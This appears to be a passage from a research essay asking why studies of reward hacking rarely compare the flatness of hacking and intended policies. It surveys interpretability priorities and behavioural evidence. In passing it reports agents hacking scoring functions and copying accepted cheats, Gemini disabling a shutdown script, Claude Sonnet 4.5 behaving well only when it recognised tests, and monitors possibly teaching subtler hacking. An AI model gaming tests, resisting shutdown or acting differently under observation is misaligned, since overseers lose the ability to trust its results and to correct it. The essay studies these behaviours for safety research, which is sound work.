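Interpretability researchers have had this problem with another measurement. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The team judged progress partly by approximation error, which measures how much of the original activity a tool fails to reproduce. The error fell, but the team could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it had to be. They learned more by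 testing whether classifiers built with the tools worked better on unfamiliar data, and the classifiers mostly did not. Researchers who reported only sharpness could have the same trouble interpreting their results.

Behavioural rates are also less clear than they look. METR found hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, and suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Some attempts are hard to classify. On one task, the agent often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as hacking but conceded that it might not really be cheating.

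The rates also don't show consistently which models hack more. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, though each had one developer's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did. Because a rate is measured on particular tasks, it is easy to act on by repairing those tasks, but it may reveal little about others.

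Vaid found that an agent with the same weights hacked 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. A researcher could therefore classify the same point in parameter space as an intended policy in the first setting and a hacking policy in the second. A basin measurement applies only to the prompts and surroundings the researcher used, and two policies that form a matched pair when they work alone may not form one in a team.

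### Research priorities and funding

Two prominent interpretability teams have moved towards work that could be useful sooner. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term effort to fully understand neural networks, and now gives more weight to research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar change at Google DeepMind. They advise researchers to choose a concrete task that would show whether they are making progress, to try the simplest methods first, and to aim to have a good indication of whether an idea is working after two weeks at most.

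Nanda and colleagues also set a higher standard for projects whose results may not carry over to the most advanced models, including work on toy models, very small language models and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Almost every policy that could currently be part of a matched pair falls into or close to one of these groups. A proposal to compare the basins of two four-billion-weight models, one of them trained to exploit a planted loophole, would have to meet that standard.

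However, neither team mentions the basins of hacking policies, and the timing does not fit very well. The two posts date from December 2025 and December 2026. Both teams had longer-term aims before then, yet neither appears to have made the comparison. The change in priorities therefore did not create the gap, though it may help it persist.

Researchers' tastes may even favour geometry. Nanda and colleagues see a strong bias among interpretability researchers, themselves included, towards sophisticated and intellectually satisfying techniques, and they expect curiosity-driven science to attract more effort than its value justifies. Curvature and singular learning theory (the mathematics behind the LLC) seem likely to appeal to these researchers. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it demonstrably worked.

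One commenter on the post objected that choosing projects by foreseeable impact steers people away from important discoveries, since hardly anyone could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think the field already has enough of them.

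There is less evidence about funding, and some of it contradicts the incentive argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in the work that estimated the LLC for language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Elliott and colleagues then extended the LLC to policies in a gridworld. Research on geometry therefore has backing, and some of the people doing it already study reinforcement learning. They have not yet compared the geometry of hacking and intended policies at equal return, and a general shortage of money for geometry does not convincingly explain why.

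### Papers judged by their scores

Most of the papers that connect flatness with hacking propose a training method, so their readers mainly want to know whether it works. The paper by Ackermann and colleagues is typical. The abstract of its conference version, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, begins with the theory about flat optima but ends with results that would persuade someone to adopt the method, such as a higher win rate and no hacking of the judge.

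A basin comparison would add little to a paper that proposes a method. If the hacking policy is sharper, the comparison supports an explanation that readers may already accept because the method works. If it is flatter, the comparison undermines that explanation, though the scores are just as good. In their experiments with a judge, Ackermann and colleagues could probably have made a rough comparison within minutes, but they reported only the gradient norm. This fits the view that researchers use geometry mainly to justify a method, although it could equally be an oversight.

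The pattern has exceptions. Lee and Yoon, and Kim and colleagues, measured the flatness of their finished policies, even though both groups were promoting a training method. Sullivan and colleagues, Scherlis and Belrose, and Elliott and colleagues made geometry their main subject. A paper about geometry can therefore succeed without a new training method, but few such papers study reward hacking.

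### Would the measurement change any decisions?

Researchers may be right not to measure basin geometry. A developer who wants to know whether flatness-seeking training reduces hacking can train one model with it and one without, then count the hacks, without knowing the shape of the basins. Rogero's review describes three main remedies, none of which depends on whether hacking policies lie in flat or sharp basins: making tests and environments harder to exploit, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and telling the model during training that hacking is allowed, so that it does not learn to disobey instructions.

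Simple methods can also settle questions that seem to require examining a model's internals. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

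Researchers can only count the hacks they recognize. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking may teach it to hack in subtler ways, so a fall in visible hacking would be a reason to check more carefully. Likewise, if flatness-seeking training removed only the obvious hacks, a before-and-after count would make it look successful. A geometric difference that held across many planted loopholes would give some independent reason to expect the training to work on undiscovered hacks, although results from planted hacks might not carry over to others.

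Behavioural tests have already misled a developer about a related problem. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. When Lindsey's team weakened that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

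Others criticize how researchers interpret behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their designers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the older research attributed too many human traits to animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes. The ape research also lacked a clear theory of what would count as language, so researchers trusted their own judgement to recognize it.

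The criticism is aimed at research on scheming, but parts of it apply to reward hacking. After o3 produced a plan to hack, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and the model answered "no" all ten times. METR took this as a sign that o3 seems aware it is cheating. The answers show that the model can classify the plan correctly when asked, but not that it made that judgement while writing the plan.

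Vaid's study relies on large samples, control groups and predictions recorded in advance rather than anecdotes. It is more open to the criticism that it attributes human traits to agents, because it explains the spread of cheating by analogy with people who break rules after seeing others do so. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation, that the record just gave agents code that worked, which would help explain why so many copied even rejected cheats. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so the rates may not hold for other kinds of work.

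This criticism doesn't justify measuring basins, because better experiments on behaviour would answer most of what Summerfield and colleagues object to. Lindsey expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally, but Anthropic's team is responding with tools that read a model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it works. Activations can help explain why a model took a particular action, which is what an incident investigator needs to know. The width of a basin shows how well a behaviour would survive changes to the weights, which matters more to someone planning the next round of training.
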